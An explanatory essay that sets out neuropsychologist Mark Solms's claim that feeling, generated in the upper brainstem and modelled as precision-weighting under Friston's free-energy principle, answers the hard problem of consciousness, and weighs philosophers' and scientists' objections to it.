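# Mark Solms's answer to the hard problem of consciousness, and philosophers' objections to it

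## From Chalmers's question to Solms's claim that feeling is the right place to start (1995–2019)

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why the workings of a brain, or of a mind described as an information-processing system, come with experience. The philosopher David Chalmers put it in that form in 1995, and philosophers and scientists still don't agree on a solution. Mark Solms is a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town who also trained as a psychoanalyst and has tried to reunite the two disciplines. He thinks the problem looks insoluble because people have posed it about seeing and thinking, and that it becomes tractable once they pose it about feeling.

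### Easy problems and a hard one

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, began by separating several things called "consciousness". Among them are the abilities to discriminate between stimuli, to report on one's own mental states and to focus attention, and the difference between being awake and being asleep. He called explaining these the easy problems, though he guessed that the details would take a century or two. They are easy because we know what an answer would look like. Each concerns how a system performs a function, by which Chalmers means any causal role in producing behaviour. Specifying a mechanism that performs the function explains this, and is called functional explanation. Once somebody has described how a brain retrieves information about its own states and puts it into words, it would be a mistake to say that reportability is still unexplained.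 Similarly, nobody who understands how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information can sensibly ask what makes it a gene.

Experience seems to be different. Chalmers follows Thomas Nagel in saying that a creature is conscious when there is something it is like to be that creature. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. Suppose scientists explain how a visual system discriminates wavelengths, sorts them into categories and makes the result available for speech. According to Chalmers, someone can still ask, without making a mistake, why all this comes with a sensation of vivid red, because even a complete functional account leaves that question open. Following Joseph Levine, he calls this an explanatory gap.

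Chalmers applied the same test to the theories of the day. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that consciousness rests on oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and that these oscillations bind separate pieces of information about one object, such as its colour and shape. If they are right, we know how binding works, but we can still ask why it should come with experience. Chalmers thinks the same question can be asked about any physical process, so he proposed treating experience as a fundamental feature of the world, like mass and charge, with its own laws connecting it to physical processes.

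Two thought experiments usually accompany this argument. A philosophical zombie is an imagined physical and functional duplicate of you that talks and complains of toothache as you do but has no conscious experience. Philosophers who use the example claim only that this description contains no contradiction, not that zombies exist. If they are right, the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience.

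Mary comes from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Then she walks out and sees something red. If she learns what it is like to see red, then knowing every physical fact had not taught her everything about colour vision. Physicalists resist both arguments, though some accept the explanatory gap and deny only that it reveals anything non-physical. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, counts the zombie and Mary among the intuitions that any theory of consciousness should at least explain.

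### Lightning and thunder

Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, begins by objecting that philosophers ask how the brain "produces" or "causes" consciousness, as though it made experience the way a liver makes bile. He thinks this wording makes the problem harder than it needs to be. When he wakes in the morning he finds that he exists, and when he looks in the mirror he finds that his body exists. In his view, he has observed the same thing from two perspectives. This position is called dual-aspect monism, which holds that mind and brain are two appearances of one underlying process and that neither produces the other. Solms (2021) gives the clearest version of his analogy for this in *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, a summary of his later book, where he says that lightning doesn't produce thunder because electrical discharge produces both.

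Solms's counterpart to the discharge is a function, described by laws abstract enough to cover both appearances. His example is short-term memory. People can hold roughly seven items in mind at once (Miller's law). We can discover this limit from the inside, by trying to keep more than seven things in mind, or from the outside, by studying the synapses involved. The law itself is neither psychological nor physiological. Solms wants a law of this kind for consciousness, preferably in mathematical form.

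The analogy shows only that two phenomena can go together without either producing the other, and that when they do, a common cause is a better explanation than a mysterious conversion of the first into the second. But lightning and thunder are both public events, which anyone nearby can observe and instruments can record. Physics also explains why a discharge has both effects. The heated air glows, and it expands so fast that it sends out a shock wave. Someone deaf from birth could predict the shock wave from the physics, but if Jackson is right about Mary, they could not predict what thunder sounds like, which is the part the analogy was supposed to help explain.

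A second difficulty is that an appearance seems to need somebody to whom it appears, whereas a flash and a shock wave would occur even with nobody there. Solms himself argues, against Crick, that there cannot be objects of consciousness without a subject of consciousness. If so, calling mind and brain two appearances of one process already assumes the existence of a subject, which is what he needed to explain. His mirror analogy has the same problem, since seeing one's body in a mirror is also an experience. Solms does go on to offer an account of how subjects arise, so this objection counts against the analogy but does not yet refute his theory.

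The hard problem also doesn't depend on the verb "arises". Chalmers does write that experience "arises" from the physical, but his central question is why the performance of functions is "accompanied by experience", and a dual-aspect monist can ask that too. Chalmers's 1995 proposal itself includes a double-aspect view of information. The real disagreement is about whether a functional account can explain the experiential aspect. Solms complains that Chalmers treats two gaps as one: the gap between experience and physiology, and the gap between experience and function. Solms thinks the first gap comes from trying to explain one appearance by another and is no cause for alarm, but he still has to close the gap between experience and function.

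### The wrong function

About vision, Solms agrees with Chalmers. He cites a review by the psychologist John Kihlstrom of experiments in which people perceive things without being aware of them and learn things without knowing that they have learned. If seeing and learning can happen unconsciously, then of course an explanation of how they work will leave open why they are sometimes conscious. (The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects here. Seth (2021), in *Mixed feelings about a hard problem*, a review of Solms's book, denies that there is good evidence that we are unaware of *most* of what we perceive and learn. The argument only needs the claim that we are unaware of some of it.)

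Solms says Chalmers was looking at the wrong function because Crick had made vision the model case. Chalmers's own paper gives this history some support. It quotes a 1992 interview in which Koch proposed setting aside subjective feelings, including pain and pleasure, because they might have no scientific solution, and studying visual awareness because it was easier. Solms wants to start instead with affect, his technical word for feeling, meaning a state that evaluates a creature's condition as good or bad for it. He writes that there need not be something it is like to perceive, "but who ever heard of an unconscious feeling"? If a feeling has to be felt, then explaining the mechanism of feeling also explains why something is felt. He finds it reasonable to ask why visual processing is accompanied by experience, but "perverse" to ask the same of feeling.

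This isn't quite fair as a reading of Chalmers, whose question included feeling from the beginning. In the passage that Solms himself quotes at the start of his 2019 paper, Chalmers mentions deep blue and middle C, then asks why it is like anything to have a mental image or "to experience an emotion". Just before that passage, he lists pains, orgasms and the felt quality of emotion among the states he means.

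Solms could correctly reply that Chalmers mentions emotion only as an item in a list, and that the functions he discusses (discrimination, categorization, internal access, verbal report) are all cognitive. Chalmers even says we cannot know in advance that explaining any particular *cognitive* function will explain experience, which might seem to allow that explaining an affective one could. But his definition of a function includes any causal role in producing behaviour, such as driving an animal out of a burning building. So Solms has to show that affect differs from the other functions not just in what it is called, and whether "a feeling must be felt" is more than a definition became a main point of dispute after his book came out. Chalmers does allow that studying some function might lead to the key insight about experience, but he would count that as a bonus, whereas Solms thinks it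 should follow as a matter of course when the function is feeling.

### Where feeling arises

If feeling is the basic form of consciousness, it should depend on the same part of the brain as all other consciousness. Solms places feeling in the upper brainstem, particularly in the reticular activating system, which controls arousal, and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region where he thinks all signals of bodily and emotional need converge. Most neuroscientists, however, think the cortex is necessary for consciousness.

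Solms's best evidence comes from creatures without a cortex. Merker (2007) reviewed experiments in which researchers removed the cortex from rats. The animals stand, climb, groom, play, swim and defend themselves, and a casual visitor to the laboratory would not be able to tell them from normal rats. Females that lost their cortex as newborns grow up to raise pups, though somewhat deficiently.

The human cases are children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres have been destroyed, for example by a stroke before birth, and replaced by fluid. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues reported on four such children and judged them all conscious. Merker then joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and in October 2004 spent a week with five of the families, mostly at Disney World. The children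 were between ten months and five years old, and he took four hours of video. He describes children who smile and laugh, fuss and arch their backs when displeased, and prefer particular toys, tunes and people. Some of them kick at hanging trinkets to make a noise and seem delighted when it works. They also have absence seizures, which are brief lapses of consciousness, and their parents can tell when a child has gone and when the child "is back". Merker gives this last observation great weight, presumably because a child must be conscious at other times to lose consciousness during a seizure.

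The evidence is still very limited, consisting of four clinical cases and one sympathetic observer's week, and Merker himself calls the subject "woefully underexplored". The loss of cortex in hydranencephaly is also seldom complete, so the remaining cortex might explain what the children can do. Merker's good answer is that the remnants usually include some visual cortex and rarely any auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear well and see badly. If the remaining cortex were responsible for these abilities, the children should see better than they hear, so the pattern fits the brainstem explanation better.

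It is harder to say what the behaviour shows about experience. Merker calls an animal "conscious" if it brings together what it senses, what it needs and what it does next, and the children Shewmon studied met the criteria for consciousness used in an ordinary neurological examination. Both standards concern what a creature can do. *The Ontology of Creature Consciousness*, a philosopher's 2007 post on Merker's article, accepts that the children have creature consciousness, the kind we ascribe to a whole animal, but adds that phenomenal consciousness is hard to prove in people who can't talk. Ward (2007), a psychologist commenting on Merker, thought his behavioural signs were vague and led to contradictory verdicts about who is conscious. Seth thinks Solms is right to warn against assuming that the children lack consciousness, but says "it remains a leap to assume the opposite".

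Solms treats this as an instance of the problem of other minds. Strictly speaking, you can't be certain that your neighbour has a mind either. But your neighbour has a brain like yours, while the children lack the organ whose role is in dispute, so the inference from likeness is weaker in their case.

### Enabling or generating

The next piece of evidence comes from coma. Fischer, Boes and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not, and found one small site in the upper pons with a significant link to coma. Harvard Medical School's news account of the study, *How Do You Know You Know?*, reports that 10 of the 12 coma lesions involved the site, against 1 of the 24 others. Solms cites the study for the claim that damage to "just two cubic millimetres" of this tissue reliably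 abolishes consciousness. "Reliably" is too strong, because two of the coma lesions missed the site and one patient had damage there without falling into a coma. The site is also only the area that the lesions had in common, so its size tells us little about how large each lesion was. In an earlier series, Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, found damage on both sides of the brainstem in seven of nine coma patients. A more recent review, *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, attributes coma to combined injuries across the arousal network rather than to the loss of a single nucleus.

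Even so, a little damage in the right part of the brainstem can abolish consciousness. Koch doesn't think this means that the brainstem generates consciousness. He calls these nuclei "enablers", which keep the cortex running but supply none of the content. Similarly, a blown fuse darkens the whole house, though the fuse doesn't produce the light. The coma studies fit this reading at least as well as they fit Solms's. Fischer and colleagues found that their brainstem site is functionally connected to two areas of cortex, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate, and that the connection between those two areas is disrupted in patients with disorders of consciousness. Lesions in the cortex can also cause loss of consciousness. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* traces this effect to the lesions' functional connectivity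 with the same brainstem site, a result that could support either view.

Solms answers Koch by arguing that the brainstem has a content of its own, namely affect. His most striking example from surgical stimulation of the brainstem is a sudden suicidal depression that began when the current was turned on and lasted until it was turned off. The report he cites describes a single patient, whose electrode was in the substantia nigra, a nucleus of the midbrain. He also cites brain scans of people feeling intense fear, sadness, anger or joy, which showed the greatest activation in the upper brainstem and reduced activity in the cortex. He adds that the main antidepressant and antipsychotic drugs act on chemical systems that originate in the brainstem. This evidence makes it very likely that the brainstem helps to set how a person feels. But all of these people had a cortex, and the stimulation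 or the drugs may have worked through it.

Studies of patients with damaged cortex also bear on the question. Some theorists hold that feelings arise in the insula, which implies that someone without an insula should have none. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel reported in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* that feelings survive such damage, and suggested that they arise first below the cortex and then again within it. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) reproduces an interview with a patient who had lost the insula on both sides to encephalitis. Asked what he would say if told that he wasn't there right now, he replied, "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf." *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who had also lost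 much of the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, but in whom the emotional side of pain was intact. These cases are evidence against the insula theory, but, as Solms and Panksepp acknowledge, they don't rule out the possibility that feelings arise elsewhere in the cortex.

The children who have almost no cortex can't tell us what they feel, and the patients who can tell us still have most of theirs. Solms's claim that feeling needs no cortex therefore depends on interpreting behaviour, however much other evidence he adds.

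Seth's main objection is based on a large body of work in which changes in cortical networks are the best guide to whether a patient is emerging from coma or from the vegetative state, which Monti (2012) defines as wakefulness in the absence of awareness. If some patients are awake but not aware, then arousal can occur without experience, which is hard to reconcile with a theory on which arousal is itself felt. Solms could reply that doctors diagnose a lack of awareness from a lack of responses, and a patient might feel something and be unable to show it. Merker notes that doctors have routinely classified children with hydranencephaly as vegetative, apparently because they lack a cortex, which would make the evidence circular. It is also possible that cortical networks track the return of thought and perception, and that bare feeling was there earlier. But this defense is awkward, because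 it credits experience to patients who show no sign of it, while the argument for experience in the children relied on the signs they do show.

Better evidence could settle much of this. If it supported Solms, we would know where feeling arises, and researchers looking for the mechanism of consciousness would have good reason to study the brainstem instead of the visual cortex. But we still would not know why brainstem activity is felt. In 1995 Chalmers called the search for the substrate of experience reasonable but incomplete, and the question he put to Crick and Koch about their oscillations also applies to arousal neurons in the pons. Solms does not expect to answer it with anatomy. He looks for the answer in what feeling does for an organism that has to keep itself alive, and he turned to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle to state that exactly.

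## Felt uncertainty: the free-energy account of why we feel (2018–2019)

Friston's free-energy principle is a mathematical description of how anything organised continues to exist. Solms and Friston used it to say what feeling is in *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (2018), and Solms's 2019 paper set out the same argument for readers with a background in psychology. Most of the argument is about staying alive, and consciousness is introduced only towards the end.

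### Staying alive by predicting

A drop of ink spreads through water, and a dead body cools to room temperature. A living body resists this drift towards disorder. Your core temperature stays between about 36.5 and 37.5 degrees Celsius, and your oxygen, water, salt and sugar stay within similarly narrow limits. Your body could be in many other states, but it keeps returning to the few in which you survive. Biologists call this homeostasis.

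Anything that does this needs a boundary between itself and everything else. Friston describes the boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of states through which all influence between a system's inside and outside must pass. Sensory states carry influence inwards and active states carry it outwards, roughly as an animal's eyes and muscles do. The system therefore has to infer what is outside from its sensory states. Even the stomach lies outside the nervous system's blanket, so the brain has to infer that you are short of food, much as it infers that it is raining.

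To infer anything, the system needs a model that predicts its sensory states. ("Model", "predict" and "belief" are technical terms here and don't imply thinking.) Free energy, which isn't energy in the everyday sense, measures how badly the model predicts those states. Strictly, it is an upper limit on surprise, the improbability of a sensory state under the model. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy explains in *Conscious self-evidencing* that the system has to use this substitute because calculating surprise directly would require knowing in advance which of its indefinitely many possible states it is supposed to occupy. He calls lowering free energy self-evidencing, because the system is gathering evidence for the model on which its own existence depends.

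For Solms, the important step is that this framework treats what an organism needs as something it predicts. A human body "expects" to be at about 37 degrees, so overheating counts as a surprise even in a hot summer. A system can get rid of a prediction error by changing either the prediction or the world, but for vital needs only changing the world works for long. *Mark Solms, Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022), an edited record of two sessions on the 2018 paper, gives the example of someone whose temperature has reached 39 degrees and who can't solve the problem by starting to predict 39. This also answers an old puzzle about the free-energy principle: why animals don't avoid surprise by settling in a dark, silent room. They would soon be hungry there, and their models don't predict starvation.

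Survival is therefore built into the model, and rising free energy is bad for the organism. Solms and Friston call this relation "proto-mental" because nothing in it yet requires feeling. Solms says he doesn't think thermostats, or even all living things, are conscious. The human body constantly regulates blood pressure, for example, but a person may not notice when it is dangerously high. He also writes that there is "nothing about these dynamics which distinguishes conscious from unconscious mental processes". His theory therefore builds on free-energy minimisation but needs something more to explain feeling.

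### The burning building

His best example of what feeling adds comes from the 2022 talks. Normally you breathe without thinking about it, and reflexes keep oxygen and carbon dioxide in balance. But if you are in a burning building, in a room filled with carbon dioxide, breathing harder doesn't help, and you have no reflex that leads to the exit because you have never been in this building during a fire. Your need for oxygen, which your brainstem had been managing unnoticed, then becomes conscious as air hunger. It gets worse when you go upstairs and eases when you go downstairs, so you keep going down. You get out by treating a worsening feeling as evidence against what you are doing.

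Solms infers from this that the feeling is good or bad, which shows you whether things are getting better or worse, and that it is a feeling of one particular need. Suppose your body recorded thirst as six out of ten and sleepiness as four out of ten, but kept only the total, ten out of twenty. You could lower the total by sleeping, but you would still die of thirst. The body therefore has to register each need in its own category, and Solms thinks this is why thirst, sleepiness and suffocation feel different from one another.

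The needs also compete, since nobody can eat and sleep at the same time. Hunger may outrank fatigue only up to a point or in some circumstances, and in the fire oxygen outranks everything. The body goes on regulating the other needs, but you stop feeling them. Solms accepts that evolution might have produced a vast set of rules for ranking needs in every predictable situation. It could not have done this for unpredictable situations, where he thinks the organism has to feel its way.

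This convincingly explains what air hunger is for, but it is less clear that the job requires feeling. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food without a map by comparing the concentration of nutrients around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and changing direction more often when the concentration is falling. "Carry on if things improve, otherwise try something else" is itself a rule that evolution can build in. Solms says that without feeling you would behave randomly in the fire and only one in a million would do the right thing, but the bacterium does far better than that. He could answer that the bacterium has few needs and very few possible actions, while a person in a fire has to revise a plan. He and Friston use the idea of precision to describe that revision.

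### Precision, with numbers

Precision is the confidence a system gives to a signal or a belief; formally, it is inverse variance. What you see deserves more of it in daylight than at night. Solms and Friston put it into a short set of equations, using symbols from Freud's attempt in 1895 to describe the mind in terms of quantities. They begin with the prediction error, e:

e = Φ(M) − ψ(Q)

M is the system's action, and Φ(M) is the sensation that the action actually produces. Q stands for the system's expectations about the hidden states outside its blanket, and ψ(Q) is the sensation that its model predicts from them. Free energy, F, then depends on the error and on its precision, ω:

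F = ½(e·ω·e − log ω)

This simplified version assumes that errors follow a bell curve. In the first term, an error adds more free energy the more confidence the system has in it. The second term adds free energy when confidence is low. Without it, a system could eliminate its free energy by having zero confidence in every error.

The system can lower F by changing what it does (M), what it expects (Q) or how confident it is (ω). If each changes in whichever direction lowers F, then M changes at the rate −Φ′(M)·ω·e and Q at the rate ψ′(Q)·ω·e, where the dash means a derivative. Both rates contain ω, so precision works like a volume control: at four times the precision, the same error has four times the effect on action and perception. Precision itself changes like this:

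dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

In the simplest case, e and ω are single numbers. If the error is 2 and the precision is 1, F is ½(4 − 0) = 2. Precision initially changes at a rate of ½(1 − 4) = −1.5 and, if the error stays at 2, falls towards 0.25, where 1/ω equals e². With an error of 0.5 and the same starting precision, F is only 0.125, and precision rises towards 4. The system's confidence therefore falls when errors are larger than its current precision implies and rises when they are smaller.

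Solms then labels the equations for M, Q and ω "action", "perception" and "affect". His theory depends on the resulting claim that adjusting precision *is* affect. On his view, unpleasure is increasing uncertainty about a need, and pleasure means that things are turning out as expected, so he calls consciousness "felt uncertainty". He and Friston use the analogy of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and shuts a small door between two chambers of gas so that the fast molecules collect on one side. The molecules correspond to sensory signals, and consciousness corresponds to the demon letting some of them through. They think the brainstem's arousal system selects signals by turning up or down the response of the neurons that signal errors.

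The fire example is awkward for the equation. Your oxygen error is large and growing, and under the equation the precision of a large error should fall, which would reduce its influence. But air hunger becomes harder to ignore, and Solms and Friston themselves say that large departures from what the body needs increase arousal, which they equate with precision. They answer that a brain has many precisions. In the 2022 talks, Solms distinguishes confidence in an error signal from confidence in the current plan. As the air gets worse, you become more confident that you are short of oxygen and less confident that going upstairs was a good idea. This is a sensible description, but it means that you can't derive pleasure and unpleasure from the equation until someone specifies which precision ω stands for.

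### From mechanism to experience

Solms thinks the mechanism explains why experience belongs to someone. A Markov blanket hides a system's interior from everything outside it, and he takes this to explain why nobody else can have your point of view and why philosophers have a problem of other minds. In his view, a system that must keep track of its own condition to survive also has an elementary self. But many other things have hidden interiors, including the programs on an ordinary computer, whose operating system keeps each one's memory private from the others. Solms and Friston even say that one can attribute a subjective perspective to a computer, and they look for what else it would need to feel anything.

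The blanket's privacy is also weaker than the privacy of experience. A surgeon with an electrode can record what is behind the blanket, but Mary could study all such recordings and, if Jackson is right, still not know what red looks like. Friston opens *Am I Self-Conscious?*, published in 2018 like the joint paper, by saying that consciousness requires self-consciousness. This seems to require a stronger kind of self and fits awkwardly with the joint paper, in which a creature can feel without representing itself at all, unless he means something very modest by "self-consciousness".

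The argument about separate needs is meant to explain why experience has qualities. If ten units of hunger can be worth more than ten units of fatigue, the system has to mark which is which, and Solms says it can do this only by "qualitative differentiation", which he compares to colour coding or flavouring. But "qualitative" can mean either categorical, as when statisticians describe a variable whose values are kinds instead of amounts, or felt, as hunger is. A spreadsheet with separate columns for hunger and thirst and a program that blocks adding litres to hours both distinguish categories, though neither has a felt quality.

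Blood pressure raises the same problem within Solms's own theory. The body can't compensate for low blood pressure by digesting more food, so it has to treat blood pressure as a separate category of need, yet no particular feeling goes with it. His argument does explain why needs should feel different from one another, given that we feel them at all, because an animal that couldn't tell thirst from sleepiness wouldn't survive long. But it doesn't explain why we feel them in the first place, which is what Chalmers was asking.

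Solms has to answer that question with the last part of his account, in which a need becomes conscious when it takes priority in an uncertain situation. But software sets priorities too. An operating system schedules programs, and a robot vacuum cleaner stops cleaning and returns to its dock when its battery runs low. Solms would say that these machines follow fixed priorities. He agrees that it would be easy to build a machine whose precisions were set to make all its responses automatic, and he has in mind a system that revises its precisions as it goes. But the equation for revising them is also a fixed rule. Engineers already use adaptive filters that estimate how noisy a sensor is and weight its readings accordingly. Any spreadsheet can run the worked case above, and nobody supposes that it feels anything as the precision rises towards 4.

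Solms and Friston have a good reply to the spreadsheet comparison. A spreadsheet has nothing at stake because, unlike an organism, it doesn't have to minimise free energy to go on existing. This difference is real, and it explains why we can say that some states are good or bad for an animal. But Solms denies that everything with its existence at stake is conscious. He therefore needs life, separate needs and flexible priorities to produce feeling together, though none does so alone, and he still has to explain why they would. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) describes a theoretical design for a conscious machine and counts its similarities to Solms's account in favour of the machine's being conscious. In this design, "gauge" processors could do the work of Solms's arousal system, and a loop of prediction and correction resembles free-energy minimisation. If Solms's conditions are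 enough for feeling, the paper's conclusion is reasonable, at least for a machine that also has to keep itself going.

Some evidence suggests that evaluating things as good or bad can guide people's choices without their noticing any feeling. Marchetti (2026), in *Conscious experience and emotion*, describes experiments in which people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them, and then tried a fruit drink. Those who had seen happy faces rated the drink as more pleasant and drank more of it, but participants reported no differences in how they felt. Marchetti thinks they did feel something and failed to reflect on it. The experiments also involved a fruit drink rather than a danger such as a fire, so they don't refute Solms, but he can't simply assume that evaluation must be conscious to affect what someone does.

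### An explanation or a label?

Free-energy minimisation occurs in both conscious and unconscious processes, so precision has to distinguish them, and it is hard to see how it can. According to Solms and Friston, every group of neurons that signals errors has its own precision, including neurons in the visual system, where Solms insists that processing can happen unconsciously. They describe the precision of the outward senses as "formally identical" to affect, and note that people normally think of it as attention. For them, affect differs because it concerns bodily needs, which oblige the organism to act. But the unfelt regulation of blood pressure also concerns a bodily need. Solms's later paper *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) allows for such cases by accepting that some affective functions need not involve consciousness.

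At the step from mechanism to feeling, the two papers mostly change terms. Solms and Friston write that the system recognises changes in its expected free energy, explain "recognised" as "interoceptively inferred" (inferred from signals inside the body), and then equate this with "felt" using an equals sign. Solms says that increasing uncertainty "just is" bad from the organism's perspective. After describing how bodily needs control everything else in the hierarchy, he adds that "None of this can go on in the dark", but that is what Chalmers wanted somebody to show.

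An identity can still be justified by how much it explains. Physicists accept that heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules for that reason, not because it follows from the meaning of "heat", and Solms could defend his claim about felt uncertainty in the same way. The claim does explain some things well. A learner driver is acutely aware of gear changes that an experienced driver makes without noticing, as we would expect if consciousness fades when errors become rare and predictions become automatic. Solms and Friston also hold that satisfying a need ends the feeling that came with it, because there is then no more work to do.

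The theory of heat, though, also lets us work out which gases are hot. A theory of feeling should likewise let us work out which adjustments of precision somebody feels. *Condensed Past, Thick Present* (2026) argues that resolving uncertainty is a universal process that mostly takes place without consciousness. It treats the difference between conscious and unconscious cases as one of degree, since in conscious cases surprise reaches the highest levels of the hierarchy, where the uncertainty lasts longest and is most burdensome. Solms also describes the transition as graded. If he is right, he needs to explain why more of an unfelt process should at some stage begin to feel like something.

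Experts on the free-energy principle are often wary of deriving experience from it. Hohwy reasons that if all self-organising systems are self-evidencing, and only some of them are conscious, then self-evidencing can't be sufficient for consciousness. He thinks a theory needs to distinguish conscious from unconscious self-evidencing, and complains that researchers rarely tackle this directly. He himself matches particular kinds of self-evidencing to particular properties of consciousness, such as its unity and its flow, but is agnostic about whether the hard problem would remain. Solms does attempt to draw the distinction Hohwy asks for, by appealing to precision, but the objection is that precision is found in both conscious and unconscious self-evidencing.

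Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, raises a more basic doubt, calling the free-energy principle a "simple tautology" because anything alive can be described, for as long as it lives, as keeping its states from dispersing. He regards the principle as a framework for building models, and thinks the claim that brains literally minimise free energy doesn't stand up to scrutiny. This would be a bigger problem for Solms than for most people who use the principle. In his lightning analogy, free energy takes the place of the electrical discharge, and it can't play that part if it is only a useful way of describing organisms, because a description doesn't produce what it describes.

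Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues, including Friston, gave a similar warning in *From Physics to Sentience* (2024). They accept that one might call a self-evidencing system "sentient" in a thin sense, because information matters to it in relation to its own persistence. But they think it would be a mistake to confuse this with consciousness, since not every system that refers to itself is conscious. Friston has written more cautiously since 2018, when the abstract of his paper with Solms offered "sufficient conditions for attributing feeling to being". In *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, Wiese and Friston (2021) advised that anyone using correlates of consciousness to decide controversial cases should treat them as necessary conditions, not sufficient ones.

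Even in the 2018 paper, Solms and Friston concede that precision-weighted prediction errors could conceivably do everything the paper attributes to feeling without anyone feeling them, which is in tension with its abstract. They answer that feeling evolved anyway, just as legs evolved in many animals although there are other ways to move around.

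## The Hidden Spring and its critics (2021–2022)

Solms's book *The Hidden Spring* brought the theory to general readers in 2021. Later that year, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published his 15-point précis of the book with a set of commentaries. These included one by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and *Consciousness and Felt Uncertainty* (2021), whose title repeats Solms's phrase.

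The book keeps the main claims of the earlier papers: feeling is the basic form of consciousness, the upper brainstem generates it, and it is a form of homeostasis. In the précis, Solms extends homeostasis from bodily needs to emotional ones. Fear, for example, registers danger, which the animal corrects by running away. To explain how perception becomes conscious, he says that the cortex supplies a detailed picture of the world in which the animal can satisfy whichever need it currently feels. Conscious perception thus extends the bare feeling "I feel like this" to "I feel like this about that".

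Solms disputes two older ideas. Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, from 1911, holds that animals do more of whatever brings rewards. Solms objects that nothing is rewarding in itself, only for some animal, and proposes instead a Law of Affect, which holds that animals do more of whatever brings pleasure. Against Chalmers's suggestion that information has an inner aspect, he asks who receives the information. In his view, there is a receiver only where a system must keep assessing how its next action will affect its chances of survival. Both arguments rely on the assumption that such a system's evaluation of its own condition is a feeling, and that assumption needs defending.

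### Two senses of "feeling"

In the précis, Solms asks, "How can you have a feeling without feeling it?" The answer depends on whether feeling hunger means having an experience or registering a shortage of food and ranking it against other needs. An unfelt feeling is impossible only if "feeling" means an experience, but homeostasis and precision explain only the registering and ranking.

Every feeling is felt, but we can't infer from this whether a creature with Solms's mechanism has any feelings, just as we can't infer whether a particular woman has been married from the fact that every widow has.

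The same argument would also work for vision. Crick could have reserved the word "seeing" for visual processing that people are aware of, called the rest "visual detection", and asked who ever heard of unconscious seeing. Nobody would have thought this helped with the hard problem. Solms comes close to doing this when he distinguishes needs from feelings. He holds that an animal feels only the need that takes priority, while automatic routines deal with the others. For example, someone fleeing danger may wet themselves without thinking about it. So on Solms's own theory, the body registers needs and acts on them without feeling. If he calls a registered need a feeling only when somebody experiences it, then there are no unfelt feelings by definition.

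Solms replies that this is "not a semantic point" and turns to the brainstem. The cortex is conscious only when the reticular activating system enables it, but he thinks that system's activity is conscious in its own right. He says its function is to generate consciousness. If this is true, it is a substantive discovery about where feeling arises, but it doesn't show that regulating needs, ranking them and adjusting precision couldn't happen without experience. Saying that the system's function is to generate consciousness also doesn't explain how it does so.

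The argument is often stated openly as a matter of definition, which doesn't help its case. World Wide's *A New Approach to the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, the abstract of a talk, contrasts affective feeling with vision by calling the feeling "conscious by definition". Solms and his colleagues later wrote in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* that pain, disgust and fright are "felt, by definition".

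A better way to make the point about more than words is to treat it as a prediction. Psychologists can separate visual processing from visual experience in the same person. Suppose nobody could do this with affect, so that whenever an evaluation guided someone through a new situation, that person was experiencing something. This difference between affect and vision would give Solms a reason to start with affect that didn't depend on how anyone uses the word. It would still be a correlation, but a much more interesting one than any found for vision.

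### Can affect be unconscious?

Solms's first claim in the talks recorded in Active Inference Institute's *ActInf GuestStream 16 Mark Solms* (2022) is that affect is intrinsically conscious. He supports it with a remark by Freud, whose unfinished project he wants to complete, that it is of the essence of an emotion to be known to consciousness. Freud knew that analysts nevertheless talk about unconscious love, hatred and guilt. He concluded that in such cases the idea behind the emotion is unconscious, while the emotion itself exists only as something that might have developed. On this view, people can be badly mistaken about what they are angry about, or why, without having any anger that they don't feel.

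The experiments are less clear. The fruit-drink study described earlier, in which people's behaviour changed but their reported feelings didn't, is probably the best evidence against Solms. Other experiments concern learning, including one that the psychologist Răzvan Jurchiș summarises in the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness' *List of Abstracts* (2023). He paired strings of letters that followed one complicated set of rules with something pleasant, and strings that followed another with something unpleasant. Participants then rated new strings and preferred those that followed the "pleasant" rules, even when they showed no awareness of the rules.

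This probably isn't unconscious affect, though it looks like it. The participants didn't know why they liked some strings better, but they may well have been aware of liking them. Freud and Solms can both accept feelings with unconscious causes. Jurchiș also acknowledges that recent studies using stimuli flashed too briefly to notice have found evidence against unconscious learning of what is pleasant or rewarding. Gaetan Mertens, speaking at the same conference, criticised the evidence that people can learn to fear something without noticing what predicts the shock or other unpleasant event. He thinks the measures of awareness are often insensitive, the samples are small, and journals favour positive results.

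So Solms can fairly say that nobody has demonstrated unconscious affect as convincingly as unconscious vision. But most of these studies test whether people are aware of a stimulus or a rule, and his claim is about whether they are aware of the feeling. A direct test would need someone who evaluates a new situation, acts accordingly, and feels nothing. The obvious way to check is to ask them, but if they said they felt nothing, Solms could answer that they had a feeling and failed to reflect on it. If he always gives that answer, no experiment could count against him. He would do better to say in advance what would count as an unconscious affect.

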